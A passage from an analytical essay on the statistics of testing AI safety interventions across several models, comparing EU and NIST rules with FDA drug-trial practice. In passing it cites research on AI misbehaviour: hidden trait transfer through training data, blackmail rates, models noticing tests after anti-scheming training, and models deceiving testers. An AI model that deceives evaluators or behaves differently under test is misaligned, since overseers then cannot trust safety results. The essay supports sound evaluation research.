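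Tan and colleagues showed that such a connection can be invisible to someone inspecting the training data. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the model on those lists. The trained copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training.

If every pair of n models has a correlation of ρ between their effects, the average carries as much information as this number of unrelated models:

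effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which the variance of the average increases because the models tend to deviate in the same direction. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.5, so the six models provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation between models | 3 models | 6 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
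| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of ρ between models, the effective number of independent models can't exceed 1/ρ, however many researchers add. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 2. Choosing less closely related models helps more than adding models. If the correlation is 0.5 within a family and zero between families, six models from two families count as 3 independent models, and six from six families count as 6. This kind of relatedness doesn't matter for a claim about only the six tested models.

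The spread of results also looks too small when models are related, because similar models give similar results. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the average is about 2.6 times the one calculated from their results. A 95% Hartung–Knapp interval would then contain the true mean only about 62% of the time.

The correlation ρ has to describe how similarly models respond to the intervention. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute. Three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models. This is good evidence that the benchmarks overlap, so improvements on all eight should not count as eight separate successes. But it doesn't give ρ for an intervention, because two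 models with the same score could change by different amounts after training. Estimating ρ would require giving the same training to several models from each of several families.

The inoculation studies are also related to one another. Apart from the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, all six tested at least one Qwen model, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues used four of the same models as Riché and colleagues. Each study shares at least one author with another. Three of the six drew on the same collection of dangerous sports advice, so an error in it could affect their results in the same direction. A meta-analysis that treated the studies as independent would give their agreement too much weight.

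## What AI rules ask for and what drug regulators learned

A company that decides which results to publish can make a safety intervention look better than it is. A regulator can demand the missing results and set a standard for how strong the evidence must be. Europe's AI rules require much of this disclosure but set no statistical standard, and American guidance is voluntary. Drug regulators have had detailed rules on both disclosure and strength of evidence for decades.

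### The EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how companies with the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign it assess each model for severe, large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and send a report to the EU's AI Office before they release the model.

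The Code requires evaluations to be rigorous in three ways. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. External validity means they are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Statistics fall under internal validity, which a company may show with, for example, large enough samples, measurements of statistical significance and power, or repeated tests with weaker and stronger safeguards. Neither the definitions nor the appendix on evaluations sets a significance level, a minimum power or a number of training runs, or defines which tests belong to one family. With the six p-values that illustrated Holm's correction, one company could therefore report an improvement on five models without any correction,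 another could report an improvement on two with Holm's, and both would have measured statistical significance.

External validity in the Code concerns whether test results hold in real use, not whether they hold for other models. A company can support it by documenting how test conditions differ from real use. Most duties apply to a particular company's model, including its widely used versions and those with few safeguards, so an average over six companies' models would do little to show compliance.

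Samwald and colleagues require some of the information that selective reports leave out. A company must give the AI Office all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which is close to the pair of tests that Bowen and colleagues recommended. For each relevant evaluation, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. Five samples can show how a test worked but are too few to confirm a rate. If 10% of the answers were unsafe, all five samples would be safe 59% of the time.

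Statistical uncertainty could have a more direct effect through the safety margin. Companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, then add a margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that safeguards fail. Suppose a company accepts an unsafe rate of up to 1%. If it compared only the observed rate with that limit, it could pass after ten requests with no unsafe answers. But even after 200 such requests, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, using a 95% upper limit. The company would need about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

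### When evidence on one model covers another

The Code also lets evidence on one model reduce a company's duties for another. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk, the company need not arrange independent evaluations of that risk or give independent evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and then applies similar safeguards to the other two.

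A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
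- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Minor gains in ability don't count if they don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The second condition treats high scores as a warning because they indicate more dangerous abilities. A company could misread it as allowing any score that is not significantly higher than the reference model's. Under that misreading, the smallest benchmark would give the company the best chance of an exemption. Suppose the reference model gets 50% on a benchmark and the new model's true score is 55%. With 100 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the difference 83% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would miss it about 6% of the time.

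A one-sided version of the equivalence test avoids this. The company would have to show that the new model's score is at most, say, 2 points higher, so a small benchmark would make the exemption harder to get. Samwald and colleagues have a similar requirement, a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors, but they do not give a number.

The evidence about safeguards is weaker because the third condition depends on what the company knows and can foresee, and does not explicitly require it to remeasure each safeguard's effect on the new model. That effect can vary greatly even among one company's models. OpenAI's confirmation policy had a far smaller effect on GPT-6 Astra than on three older models. Astra still had the lowest rate of bad outcomes, so the overall risk, which is what the provision covers, had not grown.

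The provision makes most sense for risks that are limited by a model's ability. A model that knows less chemistry can give less help with a chemical weapon, even if its safeguards fail. For deception, a weaker model may well behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its safety training. Anthropic had trained the two models differently. A known difference of that kind should rule out the exemption, but a company has to look for such differences to know about them.

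A mistake about the reference model can also spread to every model that relied on it. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Guidance in the United States

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests that a program can run and score. Public comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's list of AI news showed no final version by 5 December. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI.

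NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's purpose, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft names two sources of variation: randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. Neither covers differences between training runs, which matter for claims about training methods, or differences between models, which matter for claims about untested models. AI 800-3, NIST's report on mixed models, covers the statistics in more detail.

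The Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. Repeated runs can distinguish an agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks from one that fails on a different 30% each time. Both have the same average, but only the first agent can be kept away from the tasks it can't do. The researchers also recommended reporting how severe the failures are, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average.

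The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. It is still unclear whether those standards will define what counts as evidence that a safeguard works. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, published evaluation guidance in July that covers neither the interpretation of results nor adversarial tests of safeguards.

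Uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, already use methods from medicine. They often assign people at random to work with or without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on clinical trials, economics and psychology to set guidelines for such studies. In November 2026, NIST opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February 2027. The medical rules carry over easily to uplift studies because the participants are people, but they need more adapting for studies of safety interventions, where AI models take the place of patients.

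### How a drug trial handles several results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Its 2022 guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, covers trials that measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Companies have to choose the primary outcomes, which decide whether the trial succeeded, before they see the results. They also have to limit the chance of making any false claim of benefit across those outcomes, usually to 2.5%, which corresponds to 5% for a two-sided test.

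As with AI models, whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. A company must correct if success on any one of several primary outcomes would be enough, but not if the drug has to succeed on all of them. Alzheimer's drugs, for example, have traditionally had to improve both thinking and a broader measure of patients' condition.

Drug companies often use a fixed-sequence procedure, which none of the AI studies described so far used. They list the outcomes in order before the trial, test each one at the full significance level, such as 5%, and stop at the first failure. This controls the family-wise error rate because the first possible false claim is about the first outcome in the list that the drug does not improve. That outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, testing stops before any other false claim can be made.

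The number of models that pass depends on the order in which they are tested. Take the six p-values from the Holm example (0.001, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40). If a laboratory had listed the models in that order in advance, five would pass at the 5% level, compared with two under Holm's correction. If it had put the model with 0.40 first, none would pass. With a random order, an average of 2.5 would pass. A laboratory would want to start with the models most likely to improve, while a regulator might prefer to start with those that have the most users.

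The FDA also separates primary outcomes from secondary ones. A company may usually claim an effect on a secondary outcome only after success on a primary one. A safety study could treat the main unsafe behaviour as primary and others, such as flattery, as secondary. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, similarly separates confirmatory analyses, which test a study's central hypotheses, from exploratory ones. Researchers can look for unexpected results without weakening the main claim if they label those results as exploratory.

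### Two trials or one

A 1962 US law requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA long read the plural as a demand for at least two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials. Requiring both trials to succeed also raises the risk of missing a real benefit, because two trials that would each detect the benefit 90% of the time would both detect it 81% of the time.

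One very large trial could provide evidence as strong as that from two trials that a result was not due to chance. But it would protect less well against a faulty measurement, an unusual group of patients or a mistake by the team, because a second trial might not share those problems. Since 1997, the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one adequate trial with confirmatory evidence, which can include results in a related disease or knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. The agency often did so for rare diseases and cancer, and in 2026 it moved toward making one trial with confirmatory evidence the default.

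For a training method, the equivalent of a second trial is a new set of training runs on the same model, tested with new requests and preferably by another team. Trying the method on a second model is a different experiment. If it fails there, the first result may have been luck, or the two models may respond differently.

Confirmatory evidence in drug regulation has an equivalent in AI safety research. For example, the blackmail rate fell steadily when Anthropic trained copies of a model on larger and larger sets of documents.

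The rule of two trials is much weaker if a company can run many and pick two. If a company tests a useless drug in five trials, the chance that at least two succeed is about 0.6%, nearly ten times the chance that both succeed when it runs only two. US law therefore requires companies to register most trials that could support an approval, and applications must include the failures. AI companies have no comparable duty to register a safety study before they run it.

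### Borrowing evidence between groups of patients

A basket trial gives the same drug to patients with different kinds of cancer, who often share a mutation. In a 2015 trial led by David Hyman, tumours shrank in 8 of 19 lung cancer patients who took the drug vemurafenib. None of the 10 bowel cancer patients who took it alone responded, although their tumours had a mutation in the same part of the same gene. The combined response rate of 28% would not describe either group. Models that share an unsafe behaviour may likewise respond differently to the same intervention because the behaviour has different causes in each model.

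In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials. These methods let a company use evidence from earlier trials or other groups of patients. A company that uses them has to justify its prior and check, usually by simulation, how often the analysis would lead to a wrong conclusion.

An example shows what a regulator gives up by allowing a laboratory to borrow evidence from earlier models. Suppose those models suggest that an intervention lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The laboratory measures the effect on a new model with a standard error of 3 points, and claims a benefit if the probability that the intervention lowers the unsafe rate is at least 97.5%.

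| Analysis | Smallest measured effect that passes | Chance of a false claim if the true effect is 0 | Power if the true effect is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 5.9 points | 2.5% | 52% |
| With borrowing | 2.3 points | 22% | 89% |

Borrowing greatly improves the chance of detecting a real benefit, but it makes a false claim about nine times as likely if the intervention does nothing on the new model. If the regulator demanded a higher probability to bring the rate of false claims back to 2.5%, the measured effect in this example would again have to exceed 5.9 points, and the gain in power would disappear. Borrowing helps only if the regulator already accepts that the intervention is unlikely to be useless on the new model. That is easier to accept for a minor update than for a model with a new kind of training.

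### Treating benefit and harm differently

Drug regulators are less strict about false positives in tests for harm than in tests for benefit. The guideline E9, which an international council of drug regulators and companies adopted in 1998, requires companies to control the risk of false claims of benefit. For side effects, it says that correcting for multiple tests can be appropriate but that missing a real effect is usually the greater concern. It also suggests using p-values to flag differences that deserve a closer look, without treating each one as proof.

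One reason is that nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. Another is that companies choose a trial's size based on the expected benefit, so the trial often has little power to detect a rarer harm. A strict correction would then remove most of the harms the trial did detect, and a company could make each side effect harder to establish by recording more kinds of them.

This applies to Model F in the invented example, whose unsafe rate rose from 6% to 10% after the extra safety training. The one-sided p-value for harm is about 0.07, which is above both the usual limit of 0.05 and the limit of 0.0083 under a Bonferroni correction for six models. If the rise is real, though, people who use F are worse off. The table shows how often different rules would detect a real rise of this size with 200 requests before the training and 200 after, and how often they would raise a false alarm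 if the training harmed none of the six models.

| Rule for reporting harm | Detects a real rise from 6% to 10% | At least one false alarm on six unharmed models |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.0083 | 18% | 5% |
| p below 0.05 | 43% | 26% |
| p below 0.10 | 58% | 47% |
| p below 0.10, then below 0.05 in a retest with 800 new requests | 52% | 3% |

The last rule detects nearly three times as many real harms as the first and raises fewer false alarms, but it uses extra requests. If the laboratory used the same number on a larger first test with the Bonferroni limit, it would still detect the harm only about a third of the time. A drug company can't easily repeat a trial whenever a side effect looks suspicious, but a laboratory can often retest a finished model the same week. The retest covers only that trained copy, so a claim that the training method harms F would also require testing copies trained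 with new seeds.

Even the best of these rules misses about half of such harms, so a result without an alarm doesn't show that the training is harmless. For some drugs, the FDA has reversed the burden of proof. In 2007, a meta-analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The next year, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio between the drug and control groups had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company generally had to show after approval that it was below 1.3. In 2020, after many such trials had found no increase, the agency proposed dropping the fixed limits.

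A regulator could ask the same of a safety intervention. If a model's unsafe rate is 6% and the intervention doesn't change it, ruling out a rise to 1.8 times that rate with 80% power takes about 700 requests with the intervention and the same number without it. Ruling out a rise to 1.3 times takes about 3,600 of each. Automatic tests can practically run that many, which is a good reason to apply the stricter limit before release instead of after it.

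The FDA does not always reject a drug for everyone when it harms one group. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a dangerous skin reaction in people with a particular gene variant. In 2007, the FDA told doctors to test patients of Asian ancestry, among whom the variant is more common, before prescribing it. An AI regulator could similarly accept the extra training for models A and B but not for model F. This restriction would be easier to apply than the one on carbamazepine, since a company always knows which model it runs. The regulator could also allow the critic that checked answers on six models, except on GPT-5.2 and Mistral, where it lowered measured safety.

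### How far the comparison with medicine holds

A large drug trial has hundreds or thousands of patients, while an AI regulator may have only a dozen leading models to consider, which makes it hard to estimate an average for models in general. But nobody can test a drug on every future patient, whereas an institute could test an intervention on every leading model. It would then not need to generalise to untested models until the next release.

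Models are also more closely related than most patients. If an intervention does nothing on two models and their test results have a correlation of 0.5, it will appear to work on both about 1 time in 200, compared with 1 in 1,600 for independent trials. Requiring success on two models would therefore be a much weaker rule than the FDA's requirement of two trials, unless the models came from different families and the testers used separate requests.

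Drugs stay the same for decades, while an AI model may be out of use before a second team has finished studying it. The closest medical parallel is the generic drug, whose maker need not repeat the original trials if it shows that the generic reaches about the same level in the blood as the original. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average levels must lie between 80% and 125%. This works because the active ingredient is identical and its level in the blood is a good guide to its effect. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision resembles this rule, but benchmark scores are not an established guide to how well a safeguard will work on the next model.

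Low testing costs make up for some of this. An instruction or a checking step is cheap to retest on each new model version, so a regulator could require new evidence for each one. Retraining a large model from several random seeds costs far more, and requiring it for every release would make companies slower to adopt better training methods.

Drug trials also hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because people who know may report different symptoms. It is harder to hide from a model that it is being tested, and OpenAI's anti-scheming training made o3 and o4-mini better at noticing tests. Samwald and colleagues require companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Statistics can't correct the error this deception causes, since it affects every result in the same direction.

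The largest difference may be who chooses the tests. Drug companies run their own trials too, but they usually discuss the main outcomes with the FDA beforehand, and the agency's statisticians can reanalyse the data. AI developers have much more freedom to choose their tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals. Such assessments are useful for a company that wants to know whether a system suits its needs, but they are a risky basis for a public claim.

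IES puts the chance of at least one false finding in 20 independent tests of useless programmes at 64%, so a developer that tests a useless intervention on 20 safety benchmarks will probably find a false benefit on at least one. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the benchmarks itself, or by making the developer name the main one before testing begins. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 would not help if the developer could choose the benchmark after testing.

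## One trial judged by every rule: missed effects against false claims

Drug regulators accept some missed effects in exchange for fewer false claims. The rules for judging a safety intervention on several AI models involve the same tradeoff, but they differ greatly in how many effects they miss for each false claim they prevent. The easiest way to see this is to apply them all to one invented trial.

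The trial tests an intervention on six unrelated models and measures each effect with a standard error of 1. If that standard error is 2 percentage points, an effect of 2.5 is a 5-point drop in the unsafe rate. Each test is one-sided at the 2.5% level, so a model passes if its measured effect is above 1.96. The table covers three situations, in which the intervention helps all six models by 2.5, has no effect on any of them, or helps five by 2.5 and harms the sixth by 2.5.

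| Rule | Helps all six | No effect | Helps five, harms one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, uncorrected | 71% | 14% | 71% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 65% | 2.5% | 62% |
| Holm | 53% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Bonferroni | 45% | 2.5% | 45% |
| Partial pooling, spread assumed to be 0.5 | over 99% | 2% | 94% |
| Works on at least four of six | 43% | near 0 | 24% |
| Works on all six | 12% | near 0 | near 0 |
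| Works on average, tested models | over 99% | 2.5% | 98% |
| The same, provided no model shows harm | over 99% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Works on average, models in general | over 99% | 2.5% | 13% |
| Effects differ between models | 2.5% | 2.5% | 93% |
| Harms some model, uncorrected | near 0 | 14% | 71% |
| Harms some model, Bonferroni | near 0 | 2.5% | 45% |

Each of the first five rules produces a list of models. For these rules, the "no effect" column gives the chance of at least one false claim, and the other two columns give the chance that a particular model the intervention helps is on the list. For the remaining rules, each figure is the chance of reaching the verdict in the first column.

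### When the intervention helps all six

Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. A model that the intervention helps passes its own test with probability Φ(2.5 − 1.96), or 71%. Bonferroni lowers the permitted error per model from 2.5% to 0.42%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.64. The chance of passing then falls to Φ(2.5 − 2.64), or 45%. On average, uncorrected tests detect the effect in 4.2 of the six models, Benjamini–Hochberg in 3.9, Holm in 3.2 and Bonferroni in 2.7. A laboratory that used Holm would typically report success on about half the models, although the intervention works on all of them.

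Each model has a 0.705 chance of passing, so all six pass together only 12% of the time (0.705⁶). The cautious Bonferroni form confirms the claim that the intervention works on at least four models 43% of the time. Fisher's form, which is valid here because the models are unrelated, would confirm it roughly 85% of the time.

The average has a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.41, so an average effect of 2.5 is 6.1 standard errors above zero, and a test of the average almost never misses it. This test has much more power than the other rules because it uses all the data to test a single hypothesis, but it doesn't show which models the intervention works on.

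### When it does nothing

Six uncorrected tests produce at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.975⁶, or 14%. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg each bring this down to 2.5%. The test of the average is a single test, so its rate is 2.5% without correction.

None of these rules can show that the intervention is useless. An equivalence test with a margin of 1 would confirm that the average effect is negligible about 38% of the time. It could never confirm this for a single model, because the interval around one model's result extends 1.96 in each direction, beyond the margin.

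### When it harms one model

The true average over the six models is now (5 × 2.5 − 2.5)/6, or 1.67. That is 4.1 standard errors above zero, so the intervention passes the test of the average 98% of the time. The claim that it works is correct for the average but not for the sixth model.

The intervention would pass a random-effects test, which treats the models as a sample from a wider population, in about 13% of repeated trials. The six results have an expected standard deviation of about 2.27, including noise, so the standard error of their average is 0.93. Dividing the average of 1.67 by 0.93 gives a t of about 1.8, below the 2.57 needed to pass. Failing the test doesn't show that any model was harmed, or which one, because a small, noisy study can fail even when none was.

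The test for differences between models detects them 93% of the time, but researchers have to test for harm directly to identify the harmed model. That direct test finds the harm 71% of the time without a correction and 45% with one. The drug guideline E9 favours sensitivity over strictness for side effects, and in this trial that preference would catch the harm 26 percentage points more often. A combined rule, under which a laboratory claims success only when the average passes and no model shows significant harm, also works quite well. It keeps nearly all of its power when the intervention helps every model, but approves the mixed case only 29% of the time.

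The results of partial pooling depend on how much researchers assume the models differ. The table uses a between-model spread of 0.5, which is about right for the first two situations but far too small for the third, where the true effects have a standard deviation of about 2. In that third situation, pooling moves the estimate for the harmed model from −2.5 to an average of +0.8 and wrongly indicates a clear benefit for that model 25% of the time. A separate test would make that mistake about once in 250,000 trials. If researchers estimated the spread from typical results in this situation, the estimate for the harmed model would be about −1.7.

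Pooling can also prevent false claims. In simulations reported in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019), methods that shared information produced fewer false claims than separate analyses when the drug worked in no group. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, propose sharing more information between groups with similar results, to limit false claims when the groups differ. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) favours a method that allows for a group that does not belong with the others and analyses that group independently. Either approach would help with the sixth model, although six results give little information about which models belong together.

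### Few seeds and related models

The table assumes that researchers know each standard error exactly. Suppose each result is instead an average over three training seeds, and researchers estimate the spread from those three. The threshold then rises from 1.96 to 4.3 estimated standard errors. A helped model passes 30% of the time instead of 71%, or 6% instead of 45% with Bonferroni, and the tests for harm lose just as much power. All six models would pass in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. If the spread is the same on every model, estimating it from all the models together raises the 30% to about 63%.

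With one seed per model, researchers may measure only the randomness in the answers and miss the differences between training runs. If the two sources contribute equally to the variance, the true standard error is 1.4 times the reported one. Each test of a useless intervention then produces a false claim 8% of the time instead of 2.5%, and the chance of at least one false claim in six tests rises from 14% to about 40%.

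When models are related or all answered the same requests, the errors in their results can be correlated, which mainly affects the average. If the errors in the six results have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.76 instead of 0.41. A test that ignores this correlation gives a false positive 15% of the time when the intervention does nothing. When the intervention helps all six models, the correlation raises the chance that all six pass from 12% to 34%.

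### Setting the threshold from the costs

All these figures assume the trial's conventional 2.5% limit on false claims. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls such values arbitrary because they don't depend on how serious each error is or on the prior probability that the treatment works. An alternative is to choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss from errors.

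Suppose an intervention has a prior chance π of working. If it works, its effect is δ standard errors, and otherwise it is zero. A false claim costs F and a missed effect costs M, so

expected cost = (1 − π) × F × P(claim if useless) + π × M × P(no claim if it works)

Raising the threshold reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is smallest where a slight further rise would save exactly as much on false claims as it would lose on missed effects. For bell-shaped errors, that happens at

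threshold = δ/2 + ln[(1 − π)F / (πM)] / δ

If the two parts have equal weight, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between no effect and the expected effect. The threshold rises when false claims do more harm or when fewer interventions work.

For one model from the invented trial, δ is 2.5. If 30% of such interventions work and a false claim is ten times as bad as a missed effect, the threshold is 1.25 + ln(23.3)/2.5, or 2.51. At that threshold, 0.6% of tests of useless interventions lead to a false claim, instead of 2.5%.

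In 1,000 decisions of this kind, 300 interventions would work and 700 would not. The usual threshold of 1.96 would produce about 18 false claims and 88 missed effects, for a total loss of 263, counting each missed effect as 1. A threshold of 2.51 would produce about 4 false claims and 151 missed effects, for a total loss of 193. The higher threshold is better here, even though it misses nearly twice as many real effects, because a false claim counts for much more than a missed effect.

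More data changes the best threshold. If four times as many requests halved the standard error, δ would be 5 and the best threshold 3.13. The weighted total of errors would fall to about 15, with fewer than one false claim and about nine missed effects. A laboratory that kept the 1.96 threshold would still make 18 false claims, because that threshold holds the false claim rate at 2.5% and the extra data would only reduce missed effects.

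### What the costs imply for drugs

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this approach to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, they calculated that the limit on false approvals should be between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it should be stricter than usual, at 1.2% to 1.5%.

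In the working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measured the harm of missing an effective drug by the severity of the disease. They added the deaths it caused to the years people lived with disability from it, weighted by how disabling it was, and divided by the number of people affected. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They calculated the harm of approving a useless drug in the same way, from the side effects of medical treatment in general, and got 0.07. By this measure, missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, and somewhat less bad for prostate cancer.

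Their model also includes harm during the trial. Patients in the treatment group may take a useless drug with side effects, and a larger trial delays an effective drug for everyone. The model therefore sets the trial's size along with the threshold.

The results are sensitive to the prior, the assumed chance that a drug works, which Montazerhodjat and Lo set at 50%. Raising it to 60% for pancreatic cancer raises the best limit from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial is then smaller. A company and a regulator could easily disagree by ten percentage points about a new drug's chance of working, so the exact limit deserves little trust. The more reliable conclusion is that a disease that kills most patients and has no good treatment justifies a higher risk of false approval than a mild disease does.

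For an AI safety intervention, the harm done by a false claim or a missed effect depends on how the developer uses the result. Adding a harmless instruction to a model that has no other protection resembles the pancreatic cancer case, because a useless instruction does little harm and missing one that works leaves people exposed. If the developer plans to remove a working safeguard once the new one passes, a false claim does much more harm. The same intervention, tested on the same models, can therefore need two different thresholds.

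The FDA has begun to allow this kind of reasoning. Its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials lets a company claim success when the probability of a worthwhile effect is high enough. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the company can set the required probability to limit false claims in the usual way or, if the FDA agrees, use other measures such as the chance of a correct decision. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, call this a major break from the past. The guidance still expects the usual limit on false claims when the prior contains little information. It also mentions weighing the consequences of approving an ineffective drug against those of rejecting an effective one. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post,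 welcomes this idea but notes that the guidance covers it in a single, very general paragraph.

### When a regulator should correct for several tests

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of tests, but a company can choose how many to run and may profit from a false claim. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) examines when a regulator should correct for multiple tests in that case.

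In their model, the regulator announces a rule and the company then decides whether a study is worth its cost. The worst case for the public is a study in which every treatment is harmful, because the only thing it can produce is false claims. The regulator wants the company to have no reason to run it. Suppose the company tests J treatments that do not work, each passes with probability α, and each pass is worth b. The company expects to gain J × α × b by luck alone. If the study costs C, luck stops being profitable when

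α = C / (J × b)

If the study costs the same however many treatments it includes, α has to be divided by the number of treatments, J, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to J, no correction is needed, because each extra chance of a lucky result adds to the cost of the study.

Real costs lie between these extremes. Viviano and colleagues used data in which fixed costs were 46% of the average cost of a late-stage drug trial. Starting from a limit of 2.5% for a single test, they calculated a limit of 1.0% per test for six tests. A standard correction that is almost identical to Bonferroni gives 0.4%. In the invented trial, a model that the intervention helps would pass 57% of the time with a limit of 1.0%, compared with 45% with Bonferroni and 71% without a correction. The chance of at least one false claim would be about 6%. For experiments on anti-poverty programmes,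 where extra treatments added little to the cost, the calculated limits were only slightly looser than those from the standard correction.

The same formula sets a stricter limit for AI studies in which each additional model is cheap to test. Suppose writing the requests and building the scoring program costs 10 units. If the intervention is an instruction that costs 1 unit to test on each model, a study of six models costs 16 units and a study of one costs 11. The limit for six tests is then 2.5% × 16/(6 × 11), or about 0.6%, which is close to Bonferroni. If the intervention requires retraining at 100 units per model, the limit is about 2.3%, so there is almost no correction. A regulator should worry more about lucky results from cheap tests, because a company can run many of them.

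The formula assumes that each pass is worth the same. If one success is enough for the company, as is probably the case for a developer that wants to advertise a new safety method, Viviano and colleagues find that the regulator should limit the family-wise error rate, which here is the chance of even one false claim when nothing works.

For large studies, this approach can give a different answer from the earlier calculation. In the example with four times as many requests, the best threshold became stricter. Viviano and colleagues' limit becomes looser with more data, because running an expensive study is a poor way to seek a lucky result. The earlier calculation minimises the harm from honest mistakes, while their limit is meant to discourage studies that are not worth running. A laboratory that tests methods for its own use mainly has to deal with honest mistakes, but a regulator has to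 deal with both problems.

Viviano and colleagues assume that the company registers its tests in advance and reports all of them. They also warn that if the limit depended only on the number of tests, a company could present one large study as several small ones to get a looser limit.

### Costs of rare catastrophes

One objection is that nobody knows these costs when the harm is rare and catastrophic. Drug researchers can count deaths from pancreatic cancer, but there is no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) cites earlier advice that researchers can't hope to find the best threshold without good information about the costs and how often such hypotheses are true. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers usually decide what is acceptable based on a model's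 capabilities, without expressing the risk as a likelihood and severity of harm.

One reply is that even a fixed threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo show how to work backwards from a test to the judgment that would make it the best choice. In the example with a 30% chance of working, the usual 2.5% limit is best if a false claim is about 2.5 times as bad as a missed effect. A regulator who thinks the ratio is much higher for weapons safeguards should not use 2.5% for a trial of this size. But the implied ratio depends on the method. Viviano and colleagues cite a calculation by Aleksey Tetenov, based on the worst case over all possible effect sizes, in which a 5% test implies caring 102 times as much about false claims as about missed effects.

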